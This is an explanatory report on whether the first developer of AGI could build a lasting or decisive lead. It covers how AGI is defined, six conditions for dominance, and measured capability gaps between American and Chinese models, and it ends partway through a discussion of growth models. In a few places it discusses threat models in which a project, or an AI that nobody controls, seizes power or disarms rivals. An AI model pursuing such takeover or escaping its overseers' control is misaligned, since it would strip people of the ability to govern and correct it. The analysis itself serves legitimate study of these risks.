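# The technology gap that artificial general intelligence could open: how to judge whether a first developer's lead would last

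## The claim to be judged, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Several companies are trying to build it, and the president of one of them thinks his company already has. Some writers argue that the first developer to succeed could pull so far ahead that no rival would catch up. They reason that AGI would do research that helps its owner build a better AI, which would help build a better one still. A developer that began this process a few months before its rivals might end up with technology decades ahead of theirs, and with the economic or military power that comes with it.

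Forethought's research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) presents a very strong form of the claim. If the first AGI led quickly to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), the project that built it might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army, disarm the other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building the same thing. The project would then effectively be a world government. The note calls this speculative, and in its first scenario bottlenecks instead slow AI down, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

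People in the field usually count today's gaps between AI developers in months. These gaps stay roughly constant, because by the time a follower matches the leader's model, the leader has a newer one. A three-year gap would be harder on the follower, but the follower would still be advancing at about the same speed. The claim about AGI concerns a gap that widens because the leader is ahead. A company with the best AI already gets some of this effect, since it earns more and attracts better staff. If the argument is right, a company with AGI would have as many extra researchers as it had chips to run them on, while its rivals would have only people and weaker AI. The size of today's gaps therefore cannot settle by itself whether a first developer's lead would last, since a three-month lead might grow without limit and a two-year lead might disappear.

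### Three gaps that exist now

The leading AI company has better products than its competitors, and anyone can see much of this gap by running the same tests on each company's models. Several competitors are close behind. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that Anthropic, Meta and Google announced updates to their own leading models in the same week of September 2026 that OpenAI released its Astra model.

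Countries can also lead or trail one another, and most discussion of this concerns the United States and China. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) treats the contest between them as the setting for any race to AGI. A country's position depends on its best company's models, but also on its chip supply, its electricity, its factories and how its businesses and armed forces use AI. A country can have the best models and still trail in the other areas.

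The gap between AI companies and governments is unusual because the two sides have different advantages. The company has the better AI and is the first to know what a new model can do. For example, OpenAI judged that Astra could potentially find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human help, and then decided which organisations would get it first. The American government's review of such models before release is voluntary, and Europe has no check before release, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*. Governments have armies, police and courts. Forethought thinks a private company is the kind of AGI project least likely to end up in power, since its own government starts with far more hard power, can watch what the company is doing and can take it over by force. That seems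 right as long as the government notices in time. OpenAI's chief executive evidently takes the possibility of corporate dominance seriously. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, describes a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and argues for spreading the power more widely.

Arguments about AGI often use evidence about one of these gaps to draw conclusions about another. If one American company were a year ahead of all the other American companies, we would still know little about how it compared with China. And a large American lead over China would not mean that any single company could defy the US government.

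### What counts as AGI, and when a "first developer" exists

Most definitions of artificial general intelligence agree only on a core, which the volume by Kreps and colleagues describes as a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above the human level, with some autonomy.

The best-known definition comes from OpenAI's 2018 charter, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This standard is economic, and it leaves open, among other things, how much work counts as "most" and whether physical work is included. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) describes a shift since then, in OpenAI's newer principles, from AGI towards the question of who holds power.

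A rival definition, in *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), describes AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. AI systems are scored on ten equally weighted abilities from a standard psychological theory of intelligence, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing. The tests are adapted from ones designed for people, and a score of 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. The score is meant to measure human-level AI, not "economy-level AI".

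An AI could meet either definition without meeting the other. It might have every mental ability of an educated adult but lack the specialist knowledge that much paid work demands, and so meet only the psychological definition. Or it might have a very poor memory but still meet the economic definition, because thousands of copies with good notes could do most of the economy's work.

So the date of AGI's arrival differs by years depending on the definition. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google dates it to the arrival of language models that could do things nobody had directly trained them for, a position he and Peter Norvig set out in 2023. The AI researcher Joscha Bach thinks today's systems still fall short, because a truly intelligent one would not need to read the entire internet. Musser reports both views in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally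 believes that his company has reached AGI, perhaps with Astra in September 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, whose definition requires human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities, expects AGI in two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*).

More test results may not settle this dispute. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to test the claim that current systems are AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many mental tasks, judging it under several families of definition. Only the definitions based on task performance supported the claim. Those based on psychological tests or on the efficient learning of new skills did not, and the economic ones could not settle it without evidence that AI was replacing labour. One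 person chose the definitions and did the scoring, and the evidence is old for this field, but the disagreement continues. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments, and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. The test's makers warn that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

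Whether the claim about a runaway lead has been tested depends on when, or if, AGI arrived. If it arrived in 2023, the claim in its simplest form has already failed, because the companies that were behind then are still competing. If it arrived with Astra, there has been a first developer since September 2026, and the claim is now being tested. If Hassabis is right, there is no first developer yet. Defenders of the claim can also make it impossible to disprove if, whenever a supposed first developer fails to pull far ahead, they answer that its system was not really AGI.

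For this argument, AGI has to mean AI that can replace people in research and in production, because that ability would make the lead grow and turn it into power. OpenAI's definition comes closest if "most" intellectual work is read as "nearly all". Even under that definition, the date AGI arrives will be unclear. AI might speed up AI research well before it can do everything else, so a lead could begin to grow before anyone has AGI. The public may also be looking at the wrong model, since an unreleased OpenAI system, more capable than Astra, produced the company's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Brockman himself treats the label loosely. When reporters asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract (it once did, in the company's agreement with Microsoft). Siegler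 (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, takes this exchange as a sign that AGI has become a marketing term.

### First-mover advantage and decisive strategic advantage

A first-mover advantage is a temporary benefit from being first, which rivals can wear away. The first company to sell a new kind of product may win loyal customers, learn from their complaints and hire the best people before rivals look for them. Those benefits can last for years and make the company very rich, but they do not let it dictate terms to the world.

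The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term "decisive strategic advantage" its current meaning in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes his definition: technological and other advantages sufficient to enable the leader "to achieve complete world domination". The definition doesn't require the advantage to last. A leader whose rivals would catch up in a year might still have a decisive advantage if it could disarm them or wreck their projects during that year. A lead can also last for decades without being decisive. Whether a lead would last and whether it would be decisive are therefore separate questions, though a leader with enough power could use that power to make its lead last.

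The idea predates Bostrom's book. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good published an essay about an "ultraintelligent machine", one that far surpassed any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design better machines, which could design still better ones. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and thought it would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that people would have to be able to keep the machine under control.

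Good compared machines with people, and Bostrom added a comparison between one developer and the next. His comparison depends on how long the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence would take and how far behind the nearest rival would be. If the transition takes a few weeks and the rival is six months behind, the leader will have superintelligence before the rival reaches human level. If it takes decades, several projects will be going through it at once, and being first will matter much less. Much of the later argument is about which of these cases is closer to the truth and whether the rival could shorten the transition by copying.

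### Six conditions

The claim is really several claims in a row. For a first developer to end up dominant, all of the following would have to hold:

1. Someone has a head start when AGI arrives. If three companies get there in the same month, there is no first developer worth the name.
2. The head start grows, because AI speeds up the making of better AI.
3. Rivals cannot copy what the leader has done, whether by theft, by imitation or by hiring its staff.
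4. Rivals lack the means to match it by their own efforts. Knowing how to build a model is of limited use without the hardware, and OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 specialised chips.
5. The lead in AI turns into economic or military power. One version of this is what the research organisation RAND calls a decisive economic advantage, an economic lead that feeds on itself.
6. Nobody stops the leader. Its own government might take it over, or other countries might threaten war or cut off the equipment for making chips.

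The claim requires all six conditions to hold, so it is less likely than any one of them. Someone who gives each condition a 90% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole claim about 53%. At 70% each, the figure is about 12%. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions hold because the conditions are not independent. Very fast growth would leave rivals less time to copy and governments less time to react, so anyone who accepts the second condition in a strong form should raise their estimates for most of the later ones. A severe shortage of chips among rivals could also make up for poor secrecy. Multiplying six cautious guesses as if the conditions were independent would make the claim look far less likely than it is.

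The list also assumes that the developer controls its own AI. Forethought makes the same assumption explicitly, and counts a takeover by AI that nobody controls as a separate outcome. In that case a developer would have been first, but it would be strange to call the result its advantage.

### Being able to dominate and wanting to

Bostrom's definition concerns what the leader could do, not what it would do, and evidence about one is poor evidence about the other. In its charter, OpenAI promises to avoid uses of AGI that "unduly concentrate power", and to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. Even if OpenAI is sincere, these promises would not reduce what it was able to do, and a later board or a government that seized the company might not feel bound by them. Forethought says that any project with a large enough lead might hand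 power back, for instance by publishing its models, but that the choice would belong to the project.

Rivals also have to consider ability, because they cannot inspect intentions. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist Karl Mueller argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever the facts are. A government that feared a rival was about to gain the power to disarm it might attack first, even if the rival had no such plan.

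The ability to dominate and the wish to do so are not fully separate, however, because keeping a lead can require a deliberate choice. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only through a concerted effort to keep its technology from spreading. It would have to block profitable sales by its own companies and accept slower growth for a time. A country with no wish to dominate would be unlikely to do this, and so might never gain the ability.

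It makes sense to test the six conditions in the order a lead would have to meet them. The head start comes first because people can measure it now, while they have to forecast the rest. Growth comes next, which covers how much AI would speed up its own development and how much a given head start matters when progress speeds up. The section on rivals then considers what they could copy and whether they have the chips and money to use it. Only a lead that passes these tests can become economic dominance, for a country or a single company, or military dominance. Whether anyone could stop the leader belongs at the end, with the military question, because the answer depends on how much power the leader would have by then and how much its opponents would still have.

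## Measuring the gaps that exist now

A head start in AI can mean a capability lead or a time lead. A capability lead is how much better the leader's model is than the follower's on the same day. A time lead is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. Nobody can observe a time lead directly until the follower gets there, so researchers estimate it by finding how long ago the leader had a model as good as the follower's best one today. This estimate is accurate only if the follower improves from that level as fast as the leader did.

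Both measures need one scale for all models, and no single test provides one for long. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to full marks for the benchmark to separate them. A harder test written for the models of 2026 would not help to compare them with the models of 2023, because nearly all of the older models would have scored zero on it.

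### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe a way of joining many benchmarks into one scale. Suppose an old model took tests A and B, and a new model took tests B and C. Test B links the two models. With enough links like this, a statistical fit can estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every test together, even though no model took all the tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the method to 41 benchmarks. It assumes that a model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve:

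expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A model whose capability is far above the difficulty scores nearly 100%, and further improvement hardly changes its score.

Epoch explains that the numbers on the scale are arbitrary. It set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150, and there is no maximum. Only the differences between scores mean anything, and they can be translated roughly into time or task length. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. When Epoch launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling in the length of tasks AI could complete,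 as measured by the evaluator METR.

A capability lead can grow while the time lead stays the same, as happened in April 2026. On 20 April the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, which scored 151.6. The best American score had been about 150 until 18 November 2025, when Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the American frontier. It was also 6 points behind the top American model at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the capability lead rose to almost 8 points while the time lead stayed at five months.

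### How far behind are Chinese and open-weight models?

Epoch found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that the best Chinese models had trailed by an average of 7 months. The gap ranged from 4 to 14 months. It was widest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. The average covers models released through December 2025.

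Epoch found that between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight model, meaning one whose trained parameters anyone can download, was on average four months behind the best closed model. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this comparison overlaps heavily with the one between Chinese and American models.

Epoch's figures of seven months for Chinese models and four months for open-weight models don't show that China's gap shrank, because Epoch used different rules for deciding when a follower had caught up. In the Chinese comparison, the follower had to come within one point of the leader's old score. In the open-weight comparison, Epoch recalculated the scores many times on resampled test results and used a more lenient rule, counting the follower as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. When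 Epoch required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average gap was six months. Dividing the average capability gap of 8 points (likely range 7 to 11) by the frontier's growth of 14 points a year gives about seven months. The open-weight models were therefore four, six or seven months behind, depending on the method. Epoch's earlier figure for open-weight models, covering January 2023 to October 2025, was three months, so that gap has grown slightly if it has changed at all.

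If the rough match with METR's measure still holds, a gap of eight points would mean that the best closed models can complete tasks about three times as long as the best open ones can.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had examined, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI's statistical method resembles Epoch's, but some of its tests are secret, so developers cannot train for them. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose to publish, its model looked about as good as American models two months old, whereas on CAISI's it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI works for one of the two governments in the contest, so a sceptic might expect it to favour tests on which American models do well, but it committed to its list of benchmarks before it saw the results.

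CAISI found a smaller gap in the summer. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.ai's June model performed about as well overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a gap of six months. In cybersecurity, it matched a model Anthropic released in February, a gap of four months. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) similarly found that recent open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 (quoted in Clark, *Import AI 465*, 2026). AISI found a somewhat longer gap on long simulated attacks than on narrow tests of skill.

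In July, some people said that Moonshot's much larger Kimi K3 had closed the gap. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up and that the usual estimate of six to eight months no longer held. The evidence for this included a ranking by the testing company Artificial Analysis, which placed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol above Kimi K3. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reports that, of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot itself published, Kimi K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12.

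Harder tests showed a larger gap. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), evaluators asked each model to build working attacks from 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The strongest models gained full control, meaning they could run any code, in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none. In a simulated attack on a company's network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. These results cover one field, and the evaluators called them preliminary, but they make it hard to believe that Kimi K3 was only weeks behind in general.

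### How a gap of 2% can also be a gap of eight months

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a widely quoted annual survey, concludes that the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% as of March 2026. CAISI's tests a month later showed a gap of eight months. These findings can both be right, because a percentage gap depends on the test as well as on the models.

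CAISI's own results provide an example. It rates models on a scale where 400 points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The difference of 460 points means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task should be about 14 times DeepSeek's. What that does to a test score depends on how hard the test is:

| Difficulty of the test | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GPT-5.5 | Gap in percentage points |
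|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard | 1% | 12% | 11 |
| Medium | 50% | 93% | 43 |
| Very easy | 96% | 99.7% | under 4 |

Every row compares the same two models, with the same number of months between them, and only the test differs. A writer could therefore choose the very easy test to show that China had caught up, or the medium one to show a huge American lead.

The real scores follow this pattern. On PortBench, a secret CAISI test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and DeepSeek 44%. On PUMaC, a set of 55 advanced high-school mathematics problems, both scored 96%, or about 53 problems, so GPT-5.5 could not have beaten DeepSeek by more than two problems, however much better it was. Across CAISI's three mathematics tests, the average gap was 2 percentage points. Near the ceiling, even the order of the models is unreliable. DeepSeek beat Anthropic's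 Claude Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests, although Opus 4.6 was about 200 points ahead of it overall. Faulty questions make the problem worse, because a model that answers correctly loses marks when the answer key is wrong. A review cited in Stanford's report found invalid questions in nine popular benchmarks, at rates from 2% to 42%.

Stanford's 2.7% has a different weakness, which is that it depends on a scale with an arbitrary zero. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for the better one. Arena turns the votes into ratings like those of chess players. In March 2026 the best American model had 1,503 points and the best Chinese model had 1,464, a gap of 39 points, or 2.7% of 1,464. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's rating, the models would be no different, but the gap would fall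 to 1.6%. (Epoch's scale is arbitrary too, and its gap of 8 points would come to about 5%.) A win rate is a better way to read the 39-point lead. By the standard chess formula, voters would prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

Arena shows that people can barely tell the top models apart on the requests they happen to make. If both models handle most of those requests well, voters have little basis for preferring one. In February 2025 the best Chinese model on Arena was only 5 points behind the best American one, yet Epoch's measure of the gap never fell below four months during that period. The claim about AGI depends on tasks at the edge of what AI can do, such as original research, and a popularity vote is a poor guide to how well models perform them.

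### Estimates from the autumn of 2026

Bloomberg Intelligence also reports the gap as a percentage. Its figure was 6% in June, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and about 3% by October, the lowest on record, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). China Daily does not say which tests the figure is based on, so readers cannot convert it into months, and some of the fall could come from saturated tests. The same article quotes Zhang Yaqin, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, who puts the gap at two to three months, or about one generation of models, but gives no measurement to support this.

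In November, news reports suggested instead that the gap could widen. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai had missed its November target for its next flagship, GLM-5.5, and might not release it until 2027. Moonshot expected the interval between its major models to grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost access to computing power abroad. The article's unnamed sources blame American safeguards against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers) and new limits on chips. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) puts the possible gap at up to nine months.

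Longer intervals between a follower's releases widen its average gap, even if each new model is as close to the leader at release as the last one was. Suppose that a follower's model is four months behind the leader on the day it comes out, and that the leader improves steadily. After six months without a new model, the follower is ten months behind, and its average gap over the cycle is seven months. With a year between releases, the average is ten months and the maximum is sixteen. The real figure for China would be lower, because several Chinese companies release models at different times. But estimates of the gap will still be low the week after a big Chinese release and high just before the next one, which explains why headlines alternate between "caught up" and "falling behind".

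| Source | What it compares | Period | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025, average | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026, average | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter rule |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and earlier American models | June 2026 | About 6 months |
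| Clark, quoting UK AISI | Open and closed models, cyber tasks only | First half of 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Stanford HAI | Votes on Arena | March 2026 | 2.7% |
| China Daily, quoting Bloomberg Intelligence | Top Chinese and American models | October 2026 | About 3% |
| China Daily, quoting Zhang | One expert's judgement | October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Ahmed | A warning about where the gap may go | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |

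The figures from Epoch and CAISI deserve the most weight, since both publish their methods and neither relies only on scores that developers chose to report. They put China roughly four to eight months behind in the first half of 2026. The autumn figures are weaker evidence and conflict on which way the gap has moved, so that range is still the one to use, but with less confidence.

### The spread among American companies

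The leading American companies are closer to one another than to the best Chinese ones. In late May 2026, Epoch scored OpenAI's best model at 159.4 points, Google's at 156.6, Anthropic's at 156.2 and Meta's at 155.1. The spread was about 4 points, or under four months of progress at the recent rate. The uncertainty on each score is larger than most of the gaps between them, so the ranking is doubtful. In June, Anthropic's Fable 5 took first place with 161, according to Leodex's *Claude Fable 5 tops Epoch Index, dominates SWE-Bench Pro vs GPT-5.5* (2026).

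The order was different on Arena, where Anthropic led in March 2026, followed by xAI, Google and OpenAI. These four were within 25 points of each other, whereas the top four a year earlier had been 97 points apart. Meta was far behind with a score of 1,335. Its place near the top of Epoch's scale is due to a much stronger model it released in April.

Leads at the top have also become short. OpenAI's GPT-4 stayed first on the Epoch index for about a year after March 2023, and the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. This record is fair evidence against the idea that a first developer would pull far ahead of the others, but it comes from years when human researchers did most of the work of improving AI.

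### Models that companies hold back

All these figures compare models that outsiders can test. Epoch warns that its estimate may be too low for two reasons. Leading companies do not always release their most capable models, whether for safety, profit or secrecy. Open-weight models also tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, probably because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones.

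Claude Mythos Preview is the best-known recent case of a model held back from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave it only to selected partners. CAISI also had access, and the results it published in July suggest why Anthropic was cautious. On the test of turning browser flaws into attacks, Mythos Preview scored 57%, GPT-5.5 scored 41%, and Claude Opus 4.8, a later model that Anthropic sold to the public, scored 38%.

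How long rivals took to match Mythos Preview depends on the skill. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April, the same month Mythos Preview launched. GPT-5.5 did about as well on PortBench, slightly better on a set of hacking puzzles (71% against 66%), and about as well in science and mathematics, where both models scored near the maximum. On most of CAISI's tests, the lead over OpenAI therefore lasted a few weeks at most. Mythos Preview stayed clearly ahead in fixing real software faults (90% against 81%) and in writing attacks. Three months after its launch, none of the rival models in CAISI's July comparison had matched it at writing attacks, though the comparison did not include OpenAI's newer GPT-5.6 Sol. Kimi K3, the strongest Chinese model of the summer, scored 32% on the attack-writing test.

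The public waited about two months for a model of the Mythos class. According to Leodex, the first one anyone could buy was Fable 5, which came out in June. This delay suggests roughly how much to correct the public gap. If a leader holds a model back for two months and the follower releases its own at once, a public gap of four to eight months is really six to ten. But followers have unreleased models too, so the right correction is the difference between the two delays, which no outsider knows.

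The relevant date for judging the claim about a runaway lead is the day a company can first use a model in its own research, which comes before any release, even to partners. For example, the unreleased system that solved the Navier–Stokes problem may have given OpenAI's researchers better tools than any public score reflected. A follower that seems to be keeping pace on public benchmarks could already be falling behind, and the gap would appear in the benchmarks only later.

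### What companies know before governments do

The clearest example of private knowledge came in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (*Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*). They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models and told the US government before the public. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer American standards, which are designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up their own switch to those standards to the first half of 2027.

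Governments had begun to act before the announcement. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (The Record, December 2026) reports that on 2 December the US National Security Agency urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to speed up the same move. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which got its information from the Americans, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid.

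Two companies independently found such weaknesses and announced them on the same day. Like the small spread in the test scores, this suggests that the gap between companies is small. If either company had kept its findings secret, it could not have counted on being the only one to know for long.

The gap between companies and governments looks larger, but it is a gap in information, which can be shared in a day. The companies reported what they knew to the American government, which passed it on to Britain. Governments without such allies had to wait for a public statement that left out the important details. The National Security Agency may already have known of the weaknesses, since finding them is part of its job and it would have had good reason to say nothing. The British agency described the discovery as new, but this is only weak evidence against that possibility, because the NSA might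 not have told an ally either.

Mythos Preview points to the same dependence. CAISI could measure the model's skill at writing attacks only because Anthropic gave it access, and it ran the tests with some of the company's safeguards switched off. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) reports that in April the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI able to cripple governments and businesses was months away. But governments can have a general warning like this without knowing what a particular model can already do.

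As long as reporting is voluntary, the company largely determines how long a government stays behind. A company that wanted to use a discovery before anyone could respond would not report it, and the government would have to rely on spies, on employees who talked, or on noticing the effects. A government can also use its authority to stop research, but only after it learns that the research exists. The New York Times reported, in a story that Digg covered in December 2026, that the National Security Agency had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced no pause, though they had restricted access to the findings. A government can turn a request like this into an order.

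## Working out what a head start is worth as progress speeds up

In the first half of 2026, the best Chinese models were roughly four to eight months behind the best American ones. A gap of that length matters more when AI is improving faster, because each month then brings more progress.

The same lead in time gives a larger lead in capability when progress is faster. If AI capability doubles every six months, on some scale where doubling makes sense, a leader six months ahead has AI twice as good as the follower's. If capability doubles every month, the same six-month lead amounts to six doublings, and the leader's AI is 64 times as good.

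Whether the follower would still be six months behind depends on what makes progress speed up. Suppose each company speeds up only when its own AI is good enough to take over its research. The leader gets there first and starts doubling every month. The follower gets there six months later, and by then the leader is 64 times ahead. From then on both double every month, so the leader stays 64 times ahead and its lead in time stays at six months.

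Suppose instead that the speed-up reaches both companies on the same day, perhaps because a third company starts selling an AI researcher that both can buy. The leader stays twice as good as the follower, since both now improve at the same rate. But the follower now needs only one month to become twice as good, so the leader's time lead has fallen from six months to one. Much of the dispute about runaway leads is over which of these two cases is more realistic.

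### Growth that feeds on itself

In these examples the pace of progress changes once. Arguments about AGI usually assume that it keeps rising, and Forethought models this with an equation in which the growth rate is proportional to the size already reached:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Y0 is the starting level, t is time, and k is how strongly size feeds back into growth. Forethought applies the equation to a country's output, reasoning that after AGI a country could turn output into more AI workers and robots, which would produce more output. The same equation could describe a company whose AI improves its own research.

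Under ordinary exponential growth, an economy eight times the size of another stays eight times the size if both grow at the same rate. Under this equation the larger one grows faster. Take k = 1, and let the leader start at 1 and the follower at 0.8:

| Time | Leader | Follower | Leader divided by follower | Time lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
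| 0.9 | 10 | 2.86 | 3.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 3.85 | 26 | 0.25 |

The time lead never changes, because the follower reaches 1 at time 0.25 and then repeats everything the leader did. If the unit of time is a year, the follower is always three months behind. At time 0.99 the leader is 26 times ahead, but the time gap is still three months.

The equation gives the leader an infinite output at time 1, so the equation has to fail before then. A shortage of chips, energy or undiscovered ideas would slow the leader down. If growth stops at an output of 100, the leader reaches that limit at time 0.99 and the follower at 1.24. The leader's 26-fold lead would then disappear in three months, and it would have to use its advantage within that time.

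Real leads could be much larger than 26-fold. In an online discussion of his argument for Forethought, Tom Davidson considered a very fast software intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI software at an accelerating pace without needing more chips. He estimated that a six-month lead might then mean having about a million times as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better software). A millionfold increase in six months means doubling about every nine days. But Davidson also thought that once the explosion slowed, countries that had been behind would get AI about as good as the leader's, and could catch up if factories and robots still had many years of growth ahead.

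### Kokotajlo's argument from the Industrial Revolution

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later led the *AI 2027* scenario, tried to work out from history how long a time lead must be to be decisive. By a "soft takeoff" he meant AI progress that is fast but continuous and spread across many projects, like the Industrial Revolution at 10 to 100 times the speed. Many people thought such progress would stop any single project from dominating.

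Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and were themselves obsolete about a decade later. In a dogfight against planes 30 years older, newer planes would be limited only by their ammunition. Kokotajlo guessed that at several points in the last 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. No country ever got 30 years ahead of all the others, so the great powers kept one another in check.

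Kokotajlo then converted those 30 years to the faster pace. At 10 times the speed of the Industrial Revolution, the same amount of change would take three years. At 100 times the speed, it would take 0.3 years, or just under four months. The present gap between America and China already falls between those two figures. He put the chance that a single project would gain the ability to dominate, even in a soft takeoff, at 30% or more.

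The 30-year figure is very uncertain. A German army sent back from 1939 to 1910 would have had the only tanks, but it might soon have run out of fuel and spare parts, because industry in 1910 couldn't have supplied enough of either. In 2001 the United States invaded Afghanistan with weapons decades ahead of its opponents' and still failed politically.

The 30-year figure also comes from large countries. A country that produces a quarter of the world's output can match everyone else by tripling in size, whereas a company that produces a hundred-thousandth would have to double about 17 times. Income is an imperfect measure of power, since Cortés took over Mexico with a tiny fraction of its wealth and soldiers, but a company would probably still need a lead of more than 30 years.

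Kokotajlo also seems to have made a slip in his main scenario, in which the leading companies "go quiet", live on money from investors or governments and keep their discoveries secret. Leaks, spying and sales might narrow the leader's advantage from a year to six months, and he thought those six months would be worth 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress. By his own conversion, they would be worth 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution for six months to be worth 30 years.

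### Public and hoarded ideas

In response to one objection, Kokotajlo built a simple model to show that a project could pull ahead without innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project makes discoveries and chooses whether to publish or hoard them. It can use everything public, plus its own secrets.

Suppose there are 1,000 public ideas, the leader has 100 secret ones, and each of nine rivals has 50. The rivals have 450 secrets between them, but each rival can use only 1,050 ideas, while the leader can use 1,100. If having more ideas helps a project find new ones, the leader's advantage over each rival will grow, even though the leader makes only a small part of the world's discoveries.

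The rivals could defeat the leader by pooling their secrets, which would give them 1,450 ideas. Kokotajlo thought such coalitions would be hard to form, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He added that a successful coalition would itself be a project, so one project could still end up dominant.

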